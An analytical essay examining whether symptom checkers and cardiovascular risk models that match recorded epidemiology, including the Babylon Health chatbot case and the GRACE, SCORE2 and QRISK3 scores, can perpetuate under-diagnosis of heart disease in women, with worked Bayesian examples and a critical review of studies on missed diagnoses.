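# Whether health-risk models that match the epidemiology can entrench the under-recognition of heart disease in women

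## The question, an early case and the terms needed

A health-risk model uses facts about a person, such as age, sex, smoking and symptoms, to estimate the probability that the person has a disease now or will develop it within a stated period. Developers build these models from population data, which consistently show that doctors diagnose less heart disease in women than in men of the same age. Part of this gap is real, but part may exist because doctors miss the disease more often in women, or treat women differently once they find it. A model that reproduces the diagnosed figures will reproduce both parts, because the figures do not separate them.

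The difficulty is greatest for self-directed health tools, which are the symptom checkers, risk calculators, wearables and chatbots that people use without a clinician. A doctor who thinks a heart attack is unlikely can still order a heart tracing and a blood test to make sure, but someone using one of these tools alone has only its advice. Such a tool could match the medical literature, advise women with heart disease to wait, and so help to continue the pattern of missed disease that shaped the literature. Entrenchment here means that a disparity persists or grows because a model's output helps to reproduce the data that support the model.

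### The Babylon case

One early public dispute of this kind concerned Babylon Health, a London company whose app included a symptom checker in the form of a chatbot. Babylon also ran a general practice inside Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and the health secretary of the day had endorsed the app. In September 2019 an NHS consultant who posted on Twitter as "Dr Murphy", and who later came forward as the oncologist David Watkins, entered the same heart symptoms twice and changed only the patient's sex. (Entering one case twice with a single attribute changed is a paired-profile test.)

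The Times picked up the story, and Sharkey relayed its account in *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised*. In that account, the patient was a 60-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. For a woman, the checker gave a panic attack or pain from inflammation as the probable cause and advised her to contact her GP within six hours if the symptoms lasted. For a man, it gave a suspected heart attack and advised him to go to A&E, the hospital emergency department. The details vary a little between reports, perhaps because the test was run more than once. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019) put the age at 59 and the woman's suggested causes as depression or a panic attack. For the man, the checker added serious heart problems to the list and advised him to go to the emergency room or call an ambulance.

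Paul Leeson, a professor of cardiovascular medicine at Oxford, compared the woman's result to a 19th-century diagnosis of hysteria and said he would first want to rule out a heart attack in a patient of either sex. Pharmaphorum's *NHS GP app under fire over Cummings links and chest pain diagnosis* carried a reply from Babylon's chief medical officer, Mobasher Butt. He said that the checker shows people the most likely causes of their symptoms, whereas a GP concentrates on ruling out the most serious ones. He added that people had used the checker over 1.5 million times and that no patient had ever reported a serious problem.

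The company made the same case at more length in a blog post. In a passage Sharkey quoted, it wrote that the checker was "absolutely not a diagnostic tool" and was "not designed to highlight an unlikely and worst-case scenario". A reader copied further passages to a patient forum, under the title *Following from several other posts about gender bias, I offer this*. In these, Babylon explained that the checker calculated probabilities using epidemiological data from a very large number of studies, and displayed the conditions that best matched the symptoms. The blog post also compared the risk of a 59-year-old woman with that of a 44-year-old man. Anxiety disorders are more common in women, so the same reasoning that moves heart attack down a woman's list will tend to move panic attack up.

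This defence is coherent as far as it goes, because coronary risk does differ by sex and a model that ignored the difference would give the wrong risk for at least one sex. The appeal to an absence of complaints is much weaker. A woman who stays at home with a heart attack and is diagnosed in hospital two days later has no particular reason to tell the app's maker, and a woman who dies cannot report it. Counting reports of harm, as Babylon did, can therefore miss cases that following users up would find. Undark found no peer-reviewed randomised trial of the checker on real patients, and the company conceded that it had not yet run clinical trials.

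The checker also did badly on men, which retellings of the case tend to leave out. In July 2018, more than a year before the dispute over sex, the Financial Times entered the case of a 66-year-old obese male smoker with sudden chest pain and heavy sweating. Medical Brief's *High-profile health app under scrutiny after 'serious failures' complaints*, which summarised the newspaper's report, says the checker responded that nine in ten people with similar symptoms were likely to be having a panic attack and did not list heart attack at all. In February 2020 Watkins demonstrated the case of an older male smoker with chest pain on the BBC programme Newsnight. Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11* reports that the checker suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis and advised seeing a GP within six hours. A cardiologist on the programme, Amitava Banerjee, confirmed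 that a heart attack was far more likely.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Babylon's own account of its method. Sickle cell crisis is a complication of an inherited blood disorder that few people in Britain have, and no sensible reading of the epidemiology makes it more likely than a heart attack in an older smoker with chest pain. So the checker had faults that good population data would not have produced. Babylon partly admitted this. It called Watkins a "troll", but also said, according to MedCity News, that a panel of clinicians had looked into 100 of his tests and that the company had corrected 20 errors, without confirming which. A year later, the clinical director for devices at the UK medicines regulator wrote to Watkins that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share". *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021) made the letter public. Babylon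 filed for bankruptcy in September 2023.

The 2019 result therefore supports less than people often claim. It comes from one pair of profiles, put through a product that was also failing men, and none of the reports gives the probabilities behind either answer. The woman's result may have come from an accurate base rate, an inaccurate one, or an error elsewhere in the program. The case is worth starting from because Babylon defended the difference as what the evidence implied, rather than calling the woman's result a mistake. The question here is whether that can be a good enough answer.

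### How a checker gets from symptoms to a probability

Babylon's researchers had set out the design the year before in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018). They described a network that links diseases, risk factors and symptoms. It uses the base rate of each disease, which is how common the disease is in a group before anyone considers an individual's symptoms, and the probability of each symptom given each disease. Babylon took the base rates from epidemiological data where it existed and asked several medical experts to estimate the symptom probabilities. Base rates strongly affect the diagnoses that any system of this kind suggests. Babylon's chief scientist gave Undark the example of vomiting, fever and diarrhoea, which are less likely to mean malaria in London than in Rwanda.

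Bayes' rule is the formula that combines the two kinds of number. For a disease D and symptoms S,

P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

where P(D | S) reads "the probability of the disease given the symptoms" and P(D) is the base rate. In words: take everyone who has these symptoms, and ask what share of them has the disease.

An example with invented round numbers illustrates this. The disease is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle, which includes heart attack and unstable angina (a dangerous drop in supply that has not yet killed any muscle). Suppose that 10% of the men and 5% of the women who consult a tool have it, and that a certain set of symptoms appears in 60% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it. The symptoms are then three times as common with the disease as without it, and this figure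 of 3 is their likelihood ratio.

| Per 1,000 people | Have the condition | Have the condition and the symptoms | Have the symptoms only | Probability, given the symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 180 | 60 of 240, or 25% |
| Women | 50 | 30 | 190 | 30 of 220, or about 14% |

The calculation is simpler in odds. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 9, or 25%. A base rate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, which become 3 to 19, or about 14%. The symptoms triple the odds for both sexes, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. As long as the likelihood ratio is the same for men and women, any difference or error in the base rates carries over to the result.

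Errors can also enter through the symptom probabilities. If the doctors who supply them tend to think of chest pain in a woman as anxiety, their estimates could carry that habit into the model even when every base rate is right. In an anonymous email to Watkins, a former Babylon employee alleged that most of the model's data points came from the subjective input of local doctors. MedCity News' *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’* published the email after the collapse. An anonymous email is weak evidence, but the published design did rely on expert estimates for half of its numbers, so "based on epidemiological data" was at best a partial description.

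To turn a probability into advice, a tool needs an action threshold, the probability above which it should recommend a given step such as emergency care. In the design that Razzaki and colleagues described, the program weighed the likelihood of each disease against the harm it could do under each of six recommendations, from self-care to calling an ambulance. It then chose the recommendation with the least expected harm, with a penalty for sending people to more urgent care than they needed. Separate rules forced an urgent recommendation whenever certain "red-flag" combinations of symptoms appeared. This design is in some tension with Butt's later defence, because a program that weighs harm in this way already does some of what Butt described as the GP's job. The version in the paper was still unreleased in June 2018, so the checker that Watkins tested may have worked differently.

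Other tools learn from medical records instead of textbook figures. The American hospital group Cedars-Sinai offers patients a checker from the company K Health, and Cedars-Sinai's *Tool Mechanism & Limitations 1* explains that developers first trained it on the records of two million members of an Israeli health plan. After about 25 questions, it lists conditions based explicitly on how doctors diagnosed other people with similar symptoms. It hides any condition with an estimated probability of roughly 5% or less, though the cut-off varies by condition. If doctors in that health plan sent some women with heart disease home with a diagnosis of anxiety, the records show anxiety, and the tool would be reporting those records correctly.

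### Words for being right and being safe

People who defend a model and people who attack it often have different properties in mind, and a few terms keep these apart.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequency, so of the people to whom a calibrated model gives 10%, about 10 in 100 have the outcome. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a tool identifies as having it or needing care for it. A model can be well calibrated and still have low sensitivity. In the table above, a quarter of the men with these symptoms have the condition, as do about a seventh of the women, and a model that gives those probabilities is perfectly calibrated for both sexes. If the threshold for emergency care is 20%, all 60 affected men with these symptoms are advised to go to hospital, but none of the 30 affected women are. If the threshold is 10%, everyone in both groups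 is advised to go, including 370 people who do not have the condition. The probabilities are the same at both thresholds, and few people would consider a one-in-seven chance of a heart attack low enough to wait for the GP.

The observed frequency in that definition covers only recorded disease, meaning disease that a doctor diagnosed and someone entered in the data. True disease also includes missed cases. The detection rate is the share of a group's true cases that are recorded. If it is lower for women than for men, a model can be calibrated against the records and still give women probabilities that are too low.

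Under-caution is advice less urgent than the person's true condition warrants, and over-caution is advice more urgent than it warrants. The study by Razzaki and colleagues shows one way to count them. Doctors acted out 100 written cases with the checker, and an independent judge set the range of acceptable urgency for each. The advice was at least as urgent as the judge's minimum in 97% of cases and inside the range in 90%, so about 3 answers in 100 were under-cautious and 7 were over-cautious. The human doctors in the study averaged about 7 under-cautious answers in 100 and between 2 and 3 over-cautious ones. These are Babylon's own figures from mock consultations, and an average over all of general practice reveals very little about chest pain in women, because a checker could fail every such case in a set like this and still score well.

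Over-caution also causes harm, including needless tests, fear, and emergency departments full of people who could have stayed at home. A tool that sent everyone to hospital would be of little use, even though it would never be under-cautious.

### What people use now

People still use symptom checkers with a fixed list of questions and online calculators of long-term heart risk, but since Babylon's time general-purpose chatbots have taken over much of the traffic. In a June 2026 poll by the American health-policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% of US adults said they turned to AI chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice. KFF's March poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that most of those who had done so in the past year wanted quick advice, and some cited trouble affording or reaching care. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments,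 Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Yam (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that some people use chatbots to diagnose themselves. Nearly all of these users found the information helpful, though that does not show it was correct.

The growth matters especially for heart disease because it includes people at the ages when heart attacks stop being rare. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. It also found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care.

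The large technology companies have built products for this demand. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) surveys five of these products, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet's subsidiary Verily. Some are more self-directed than others. Verily has licensed clinicians review users' records, and Amazon's assistant can pass a user on to a human provider. Several take in medical records and data from wearables, and in July 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a health feature in ChatGPT that lets US users connect both (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). A chatbot that can read a user's record has more information than Babylon's checker had, but that information includes whatever earlier doctors wrote, including any label of anxiety.

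Chatbots of this kind learn associations between sex, symptoms and diagnoses from enormous amounts of text, rather than looking up a base rate and applying Bayes' rule to it. Only testing can show whether their advice changes with a patient's sex.

Some makers of triage tools exclude chest pain. eMed, which agreed to buy most of Babylon's assets, states in its *instructions for use* that its triage tool is not for symptoms of a heart attack, including severe chest pain. This is prudent, but it requires users to recognise a possible heart attack before they consult the tool. A woman who attributes her nausea and tight chest to stress will not know that the exclusion applies to her.

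### The argument in five premises

The claim that such tools entrench the under-recognition of heart disease in women is really a chain of separate claims:

1. The tool matches published or recorded data.
2. Those data leave out a larger share of heart disease in women than in men.
3. The tool turns the lower probability it computes for a woman into less urgent advice.
4. People act on the advice.
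5. The records that result feed into the data from which developers build later models.

Women can be harmed even if the fifth premise is false. Someone who stays at home with a blocked artery because an app suggested panic is worse off whether or not any dataset changes. The fifth premise would make the problem sustain itself. The second premise separates two faults that can produce the same advice. If the data were complete, a woman could still get under-cautious advice through the third premise alone, as the 30 women in the example did, and lowering the threshold would be enough to fix this. If the data are incomplete, her estimated probability is also wrong, and lowering the threshold makes up for only some of the error.

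The Babylon case bears directly on the third premise, but only for a single profile. Its only support for the first premise is the company's claim, and the men's results count against that claim. No report identified a patient who followed the advice and came to harm, so the case provides no evidence on the fourth premise. It provides none on the fifth either, but the K Health checker is more relevant there. According to Cedars-Sinai, after the initial training on Israeli records, the developers retrained the algorithm on information from the platform's own digital interviews and from the clinicians who practise on it. This means that information from users has returned to the training data in at least one product, but it does not show that cases of missed heart disease have entered the data that way.

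## What it means for a risk model to match the evidence

The first premise is that a tool matches published or recorded data. Babylon relied on it when it said that its probabilities came from epidemiology. A developer who says this could be making any of four claims:

1. The model reproduces the ratio between men's and women's risk in published studies.
2. It is calibrated to recorded outcomes across everyone together.
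3. It is calibrated to recorded outcomes within each sex.
4. It is calibrated to true disease.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. Suppose that over ten years doctors record heart disease in 80 of 1,000 men and 40 of 1,000 women, and that they miss nobody among the men but a further 10 people among the women. Three models might then look like this:

| Average risk given to men | Average risk given to women | What the model gets right | What it gets wrong |
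|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | The ratio of two to one | It predicts 240 recorded cases, and there are 120 |
| 6% | 6% | The total of 120 recorded cases | Too low for men, too high for women |
| 8% | 4% | The recorded cases in each sex | Too low for women, whose true risk is 5% |

A model that gets both the ratio and the total right must also give each sex the right average, but calibration within each sex requires more. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) writes the condition as E[Y | s, z] = s, where Y is the outcome, s the predicted risk and z the group. Predictions and outcomes must agree among women alone and among men alone, at every level of predicted risk. A model could give half of women a risk of 2% and the other half 6%, when 1% of the first half and 7% of the second develop the disease. The average for women would be right, but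 the prediction for the higher-risk half would be too low.

*Prediction of cardiovascular disease risk in women* compared ten-year predictions from PREVENT, the American Heart Association's current cardiovascular risk calculator, with what happened to 3,983 women. The predictions closely matched outcomes for women at low and medium risk. PREVENT underestimated risk for women at the highest risk, and the error was largest at ages 65 to 79.

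Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction models in the Chinese population* combined seven validations of the Pooled Cohort Equations, an older American calculator, and found that they predicted too many events in Chinese men and too few in Chinese women. In a mixed sample, the two errors partly offset each other, so the equations look more accurate overall than they are for either sex.

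Some risk models match observed event rates more closely in women than in men. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested three calculators on 63,845 Chinese men and 15,652 Chinese women. For every 100 events that the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted in each sex, 65 occurred in men and 85 in women. For China-PAR, a model built on Chinese data, the figures were 82 and 52, so it greatly overstated women's risk. PREVENT underestimated risk, with 129 events in men and about 103 in women for every 100 predicted.

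Comparing a model with records cannot establish the fourth claim, because records leave out the missed cases. Treatment also complicates the third claim. If doctors give preventive drugs to people with high predicted risk and the drugs work, fewer events will occur than the model predicted, even if it was right about what would have happened without the drugs.

### The case for using sex

In *Machine learning reveals sex-specific associations* (2023), Kwak, Lee and colleagues followed 258,279 Koreans with no known cardiovascular disease from 2009 or 2010 until 2019. Men had 1.78 heart attacks per 1,000 people per year and women had 0.93, although the women were slightly older (median age 56, against 55 for men). If the true rates were equal, doctors would have to be detecting heart attacks in women only about half as often as in men. Missed diagnosis could explain some of the gap, but to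 explain all of it, missed diagnosis would have to be very common and affect women far more than men.

Two details in the same data limit how a developer can use that ratio. First, 31% of the men smoked, compared with 1.5% of the women, so smoking explains part of the gap, and a model that already includes smoking should give less weight to sex. Second, the rates of heart failure were almost the same, at 2.85 and 2.71, so a checker that applied the heart attack ratio to heart problems in general would be badly wrong about women's risk of heart failure.

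Kwak and colleagues did not break the rates down by age, which matters because women tend to have heart attacks later. In *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026) used UK Biobank, a long-term study of British volunteers, to compare PREVENT, SCORE2 and QRISK3, the calculators that the main American, European and British guidelines recommend. Each calculator defines a cardiovascular event differently. Over ten years, 1.6% of the women and 3.7% of the men had an event by SCORE2's definition, 1.9% and 4.2% by PREVENT's, and 4.2% and 8.5% by QRISK3's. Men had between 2.0 and 2.3 times the women's risk on every definition, but the women's risk was more than twice as high by QRISK3's definition as by either of the others. A developer can therefore build a model that reproduces the published ratio of men's to women's risk without having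 decided which events it should predict.

All three calculators have separate equations for men and women. They all use age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, although SCORE2 has a separate version for diabetes. PREVENT adds kidney function and current medication. QRISK3, built from the records of British general practices, adds many other factors, including ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation, family history, migraine and severe mental illness.

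The published SCORE2 equations are short enough to work through by hand. In this example, a man and a woman are both 60-year-old smokers with a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg, total cholesterol of 6 mmol/L and HDL ("good") cholesterol of 1.3 mmol/L. The age and cholesterol values are the equations' reference values, so only smoking and blood pressure change the result from the baseline.

| Step | Man | Woman |
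|---|---|---|
| Ten-year risk of a non-smoker with a blood pressure of 120 | 3.95% | 2.24% |
| Smoking multiplies the event rate by | 1.82 | 2.17 |
| A blood pressure of 140 multiplies it by | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Ten-year risk before regional adjustment | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Ten-year risk after adjustment for a low-risk country | 9.4% | 6.9% |

The man's risk is about 1.4 times the woman's. If neither smoked, his risk would be 6.1% and hers 4.1%. That ratio is higher, at 1.5, because smoking raises a woman's risk by a larger factor than a man's. One fixed correction for sex could not reproduce both ratios, which is a reason to fit separate equations for men and women.

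The gain from separate equations may be small, though. *Cardiovascular risk prediction models for women in the general population* counted 285 models for women: 160 were fitted to women alone, and 125 used sex as one predictor among others. The two kinds ranked people by risk about equally well. Only 2 of the 160 included any predictor specific to women, such as reproductive history.

In UK Biobank, all three calculators ranked women's risk somewhat more accurately than men's. They tended to overestimate risk, particularly in older people, which may be partly because volunteers are usually healthier than average. In its developers' validation, QRISK3 instead underestimated risk, predicting events in 4.7% of women when 5.8% had them, and in 6.4% of men when 7.5% did. A model that is well calibrated in one population may not be in another. Kastrati and colleagues also rated all three calculators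 at high risk of bias. For SCORE2, 12 of the 45 source cohorts had not recorded non-fatal events.

These calculators also estimate something different from what a symptom checker estimates. They give the chance of an event over ten years in people with no known disease, so the woman's 6.9% is not the chance that her chest pain tonight is a heart attack. A developer could build a well-validated calculator into a symptom checker and still have no evidence that the checker's probabilities for acute coronary syndrome were right.

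### What happens when sex is left out

Whether removing sex from a model helps women depends on the threshold for emergency care. In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with base rates of 10% and 5%, the symptoms gave a probability of 25% for men and 14% for women. Of the 460 people with the symptoms, 90 had the condition, so a model that ignored sex would give them all a probability of just under 20%. If the threshold were 20%, the 60 affected men would no longer be advised to go to hospital, and the 30 affected women still would not be. If it were 15%, both groups would be advised to go, whereas the original model would send only the men. But lowering the threshold to 13% in the original model would help the same women without giving anyone a false probability.

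The same thing happens outside medicine. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that tools that predict reoffending without using gender tend to overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's, and that adding group membership to a model typically corrects such errors.

Deleting the sex variable often changes less than the arithmetic suggests, because other measurements carry some of the same information. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* (Mihan, Pandey and Van Spall, 2024) describes a study of 109,490 American patients in which machine-learning models identified a smaller share of later cardiovascular cases in women than in men. Removing attributes such as sex did not significantly reduce the disparity.

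Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, tried 16 combinations of training data and predictors, some with sex and some without, on a public set of heart failure records. In 13 of the 16, the models missed a larger share of deaths in women than in men, by between 3 and 18 percentage points. The size of the difference is unreliable because the data set has only 299 patients, including 34 women who died. But the result is consistent with the larger study's finding that leaving sex out does not solve the problem.

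The best-documented example in heart disease is the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events (GRACE) score, which left out sex and, as a result, probably served women worse. It estimates the chance that a patient with acute coronary syndrome will die in hospital. Doctors use it for patients whose heart tracing lacks the pattern known as ST elevation. When the estimate exceeds 3%, guidelines recommend early invasive treatment, meaning prompt imaging of the coronary arteries and repair where needed. Version 2.0 uses eight variables, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail), but not sex. Most of the patients whose data researchers used to develop the score were men.

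Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues (2022), in *Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score*, tested GRACE 2.0 on 420,781 patients in the UK and Switzerland. It performed well on the usual overall measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. The AUC was 0.86 for men and 0.82 for women, where 0.5 is no better than chance. But a score can rank patients correctly and still give all of them too low a risk, and GRACE 2.0 underestimated deaths in both sexes, more so in women. As a result, it placed some high-risk women in the group with a predicted risk below 3%, for whom the score does not indicate early invasive treatment.

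Creatinine shows how this can happen unintentionally. Healthy women normally have lower creatinine than healthy men, so the same level can indicate worse kidney function in a woman. In the UK data, women had lower creatinine than men, but their estimated kidney function was also lower when the estimate allowed for sex. The score had no means of allowing for this difference, so women's lower creatinine counted as a sign of healthier kidneys.

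For GRACE 3.0, Wenzl and colleagues trained separate machine-learning models for men and women, using the same eight variables and the old score's estimate. In Swiss patients, the AUC rose to 0.91 for men and 0.87 for women, so risk was still ranked more accurately among men, but calibration was good for both sexes. In the British validation group, 7.9% of women moved up into the high-risk group and 2.7% moved down, while 3.6% of men moved up and 5.8% moved down. In Switzerland, the net change for women was under one percentage point, and the main effect was moving men down.

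In a larger test in 2025, *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome*, Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues applied GRACE 3.0 to some 209,000 patients in seven countries. The AUC was 0.90 and calibration was good overall, though the average error was uncertain enough that there could be real differences between countries. They also used data from a randomised trial to predict who would benefit from early invasive treatment. The patients with the highest predicted benefit were younger and more often women, whereas a high risk of death is associated with old age. So a better estimate of a woman's risk does not by itself show whether early treatment would help her.

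GRACE is strong evidence that sex belongs in a risk model, and that a good overall result can hide a worse one for women. It is also an unusually easy case, because the outcome is death in hospital, which records seldom miss, and every patient in the data had already been diagnosed with heart disease. The 420,781 patients would not have included a woman whose doctor diagnosed anxiety and sent her home.

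### The case against

One objection to sex-specific equations is that they underestimate women's risk if women's heart disease is under-recorded. A pooled model would spread the error over both sexes, which might make women's estimates more accurate, but only by luck, because the amount by which pooling changes them is unrelated to the number of missed cases.

Correct probabilities can still lead to unequal care. In *Sex inequalities in cardiovascular risk prediction*, Elliott, Bodinier and colleagues (2024) recalibrated QRISK3 in UK Biobank and applied the British threshold for offering statins, a ten-year risk of 10%. That threshold flagged 53.7% of the men who went on to have a cardiovascular event, but only 16.8% of the women who did. A 5% threshold flagged 58.5% of these women. However, lowering the threshold also flags more women who do not go on to have an event. With the Pooled Cohort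 Equations, in the same study, a 5% threshold flagged half of the women who later had an event and a quarter of those who did not.

This is a serious problem, but it comes from the threshold rather than the use of sex. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) reports a compatible result for PREVENT, which ranked women against other women more accurately than it ranked men against other men. Comparisons between a man and a woman still showed a disparity, so better accuracy among women did not guarantee them an advantage when competing with men for the same treatment.

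### Whether the user is asking about a population

Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*. They tested three checkers whose answers changed with the patient's stated sex, though not always to the woman's disadvantage. They argue that a person with symptoms "is not asking an epidemiological question". What matters to a woman, they write, is the predictive value of her own symptoms, not how common that presentation is among women.

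Studies of "typical" and "atypical" heart attacks measure the chance of a symptom given the disease, P(S | D). The user of a risk model needs the chance of the disease given the symptom, P(D | S), and the two are easy to confuse. Women with acute coronary syndrome are somewhat less likely than men to report chest pressure, but it does not follow that chest pressure is less likely to be acute coronary syndrome in a woman than in a man.

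In another invented example, the base rates are still 10% and 5%, and chest pressure occurs in 80% of men with the condition and 20% of men without it, and in 72% of women with it and 18% of women without it. The symptom is less common in women whether or not they have the condition, but in both sexes it is four times as common in people with the condition as in people without it.

| Per 1,000 people | Probability with chest pressure | Probability without chest pressure |
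|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 of 260, or 31% | 20 of 740, or 2.7% |
| Women | 36 of 207, or 17% | 14 of 793, or 1.8% |

A checker should not lower its risk estimate for a woman with chest pressure because the symptom is less typical of women, since it is exactly as informative in her as in a man. It would also be wrong to infer that a woman without chest pressure is probably having a heart attack. Heart attacks without chest pressure make up a larger share of women's cases than men's (28% here, against 20%), but her probability of having one is still low. The absence of chest pressure should, however, reassure her less than it would a man, because it cuts men's odds to a quarter and women's only to about a third. Khan and Paasche-Orlow acknowledge that it is unsettled whether chest pressure is equally informative in both sexes.

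The objection does not show that using base rates is wrong in itself. The predictive value that Khan and Paasche-Orlow ask for is P(D | S), and calculating it with Bayes' rule requires P(D). In the table, the symptom carries the same weight for both sexes, and the gap between 31% and 17% comes entirely from the base rates. If those are right, a checker that gave both people the same figure would misinform at least one of them. Any probability for an individual comes from what happened to people who resembled her, so the modeller has to choose which resemblances to count. Khan and Paasche-Orlow would flag for investigation any result that changes with sex without a clinical rationale specific to the case. This is a reasonable prompt to look further, but it would also flag results from a perfectly calibrated model.

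Better evidence about the individual shrinks the role of the base rate. A finding 100 times as common with the condition as without it would raise the men's probability from 10% to 92% and the women's from 5% to 84%, so sex would hardly matter. A hospital can get evidence nearly this strong from a heart tracing and blood tests, but a self-directed tool has only a description of symptoms, so its answers depend heavily on the base rates its developers chose.

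Khan and Paasche-Orlow also make a better objection to those base rates. Studies of acute coronary syndrome mostly describe people who reached an emergency department or another clinic, and nobody has comparable data on people who type their symptoms into a checker. The sex ratio among those users could be wider or narrower than the published one. It would be wider, for example, if women tended to consult a tool about milder chest pain. A developer who takes a ratio from hospital studies, or from the general population, assumes that it also holds for the tool's users.

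Khan and Paasche-Orlow add that recommendations for urgent care should be based on a person's absolute risk, not on a comparison between the sexes. Even if Babylon's comparison of a 59-year-old woman with a younger man were accurate, it would not settle whether a woman of that age who smokes and has sudden chest pain should go to hospital.

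## How often heart disease in women is missed

The second premise is that recorded data leave out a larger share of heart disease in women than in men. Articles on the subject often conflate three problems. The first is that women tend to develop coronary disease later than men and more often have forms of it that standard tests detect poorly. The second is that doctors may fail to recognise a heart attack in a woman, and the third is that they may treat her less intensively once they have recognised it. A case is missing from the records only if doctors fail to recognise it. A woman who gets no stent or statin after her diagnosis is still recorded as having had a heart attack, and if the lack of treatment leads to a second one, that is recorded too.

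### Wrong first diagnoses

The most quoted British figure comes from a University of Leeds study, *Impact of initial hospital diagnosis on mortality for acute myocardial infarction* (Wu, Gale, Hall and colleagues, 2018). The study used the national register of heart attacks for hospitals in England and Wales, and included 564,412 adults who left hospital between April 2004 and March 2013 with a final diagnosis of heart attack. In 29.9% of cases, the patient's first diagnosis was different.

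The university's press release, *Heart attacks in women more likely to be missed*, reported that women had a 59% higher chance than men of a wrong first diagnosis for STEMI, the type of heart attack that shows ST elevation on the heart tracing and usually means a completely blocked artery. For NSTEMI, the type without that pattern, the figure was 41%. Both figures compare odds, which makes the differences sound larger than they would as probabilities. If 20% of men with STEMI had a wrong first diagnosis (odds of 1 to 4), 59% higher odds would mean about 28% of women did, or 1.4 times the men's rate.

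Age may explain part of this. According to GetDoc's *One in three heart attack cases 'misdiagnosed'*, a critical summary of the study, wrong first diagnoses were also more common in patients over 83 and in those with heart failure or a fast heart rate, and women who have heart attacks are older on average than men who do. The study adjusted its survival results for several variables, according to its abstract, but neither the abstract nor the press release lists the factors, if any, used to adjust the odds by sex.

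"Wrong" diagnoses also include those of patients whose doctors recognised a heart attack but named the other type, and of patients with "chest pain of uncertain cause". Only 3.3% of the STEMI patients and 17.9% of the NSTEMI patients were first given some other diagnosis altogether. Only about half to three-fifths of those patients received aspirin in hospital, and as a group they died sooner than similar patients who were correctly diagnosed from the start. Wu and colleagues estimated that correct first diagnoses might have prevented about 250 deaths a year. Not every wrong first diagnosis was a mistake, though, because the signs of a heart attack can develop after the patient arrives.

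The study has a more basic limitation as evidence for the second premise, because every patient in it eventually received the right diagnosis and so is recorded as having had a heart attack. The 59% figure describes delay, which can kill, but doesn't estimate how many women's heart attacks are missing from the records. Like the GRACE data, the register leaves out women whose doctors never made the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues also excluded patients who died in hospital.

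A study of 41,828 patients at a chest-pain unit comes a little closer to measuring how often doctors miss the disease. Healio's *ACS misdiagnosed more often in women vs. men* (2021) reports that 93% of the patients had an inconclusive first heart tracing, so the doctors had to rely on their judgement. Among these patients, the doctors suspected acute coronary syndrome in 39% of the women and 44.5% of the men. Even accurate doctors would suspect it less often in women, because a smaller share of women with chest pain have it. A more useful comparison is among the patients who did have it, where the doctors initially misdiagnosed 5% of the women and a smaller share of the men. That disparity is real, but far smaller than a reader would expect after taking "59%" as the share of heart attacks that doctors miss.

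### The claim about women under 55

*Young Women Are 7 Times More Likely Than Men to Be Sent Home* (Cassella, 2026) makes a stronger claim about younger women. Its full headline adds "during a heart attack", but the article itself says that American women under 55 are seven times more likely than men to leave the emergency department without proper cardiac testing. One of the papers it links in support appears to be an analysis of emergency visits that the cardiology news site TCTMD covered in *Acute MI Workup in Emergency Departments Varies by Sex and Race*. The investigators said their database held too little detail to compare heart attack diagnoses.

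*Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (Pope and colleagues, 2000) used data from a trial in ten American hospitals, which had enrolled 10,689 patients with chest pain or other symptoms that suggested a heart problem. The hospitals mistakenly sent home 19 of the 889 patients who turned out to have had a heart attack (2.1%) and 22 of the 966 with unstable angina (2.3%). Women under 55 with either condition had 6.7 times the odds of being mistakenly sent home.

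The result is imprecise because it is based on 41 people of both sexes and all ages, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 32.5. If hospitals sent home 2% of comparable patients, an odds ratio of 6.7 would mean they sent home about 12% of women under 55, but the interval allows anything from 3% to 40%. The finding also covers heart attacks and unstable angina together, so "during a heart attack" goes beyond what Pope and colleagues found. When they looked at heart attacks alone, they reported that being nonwhite and having a normal or inconclusive heart tracing raised the odds of being sent home, but they did not report the same for being a young woman.

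The study is also more than 25 years old, and its patients came in before hospitals had today's sensitive blood tests. It is still decent evidence that American emergency departments once sent home too many young women with heart disease, but it is poor evidence for the figure of seven and can't show whether the problem persists in 2026.

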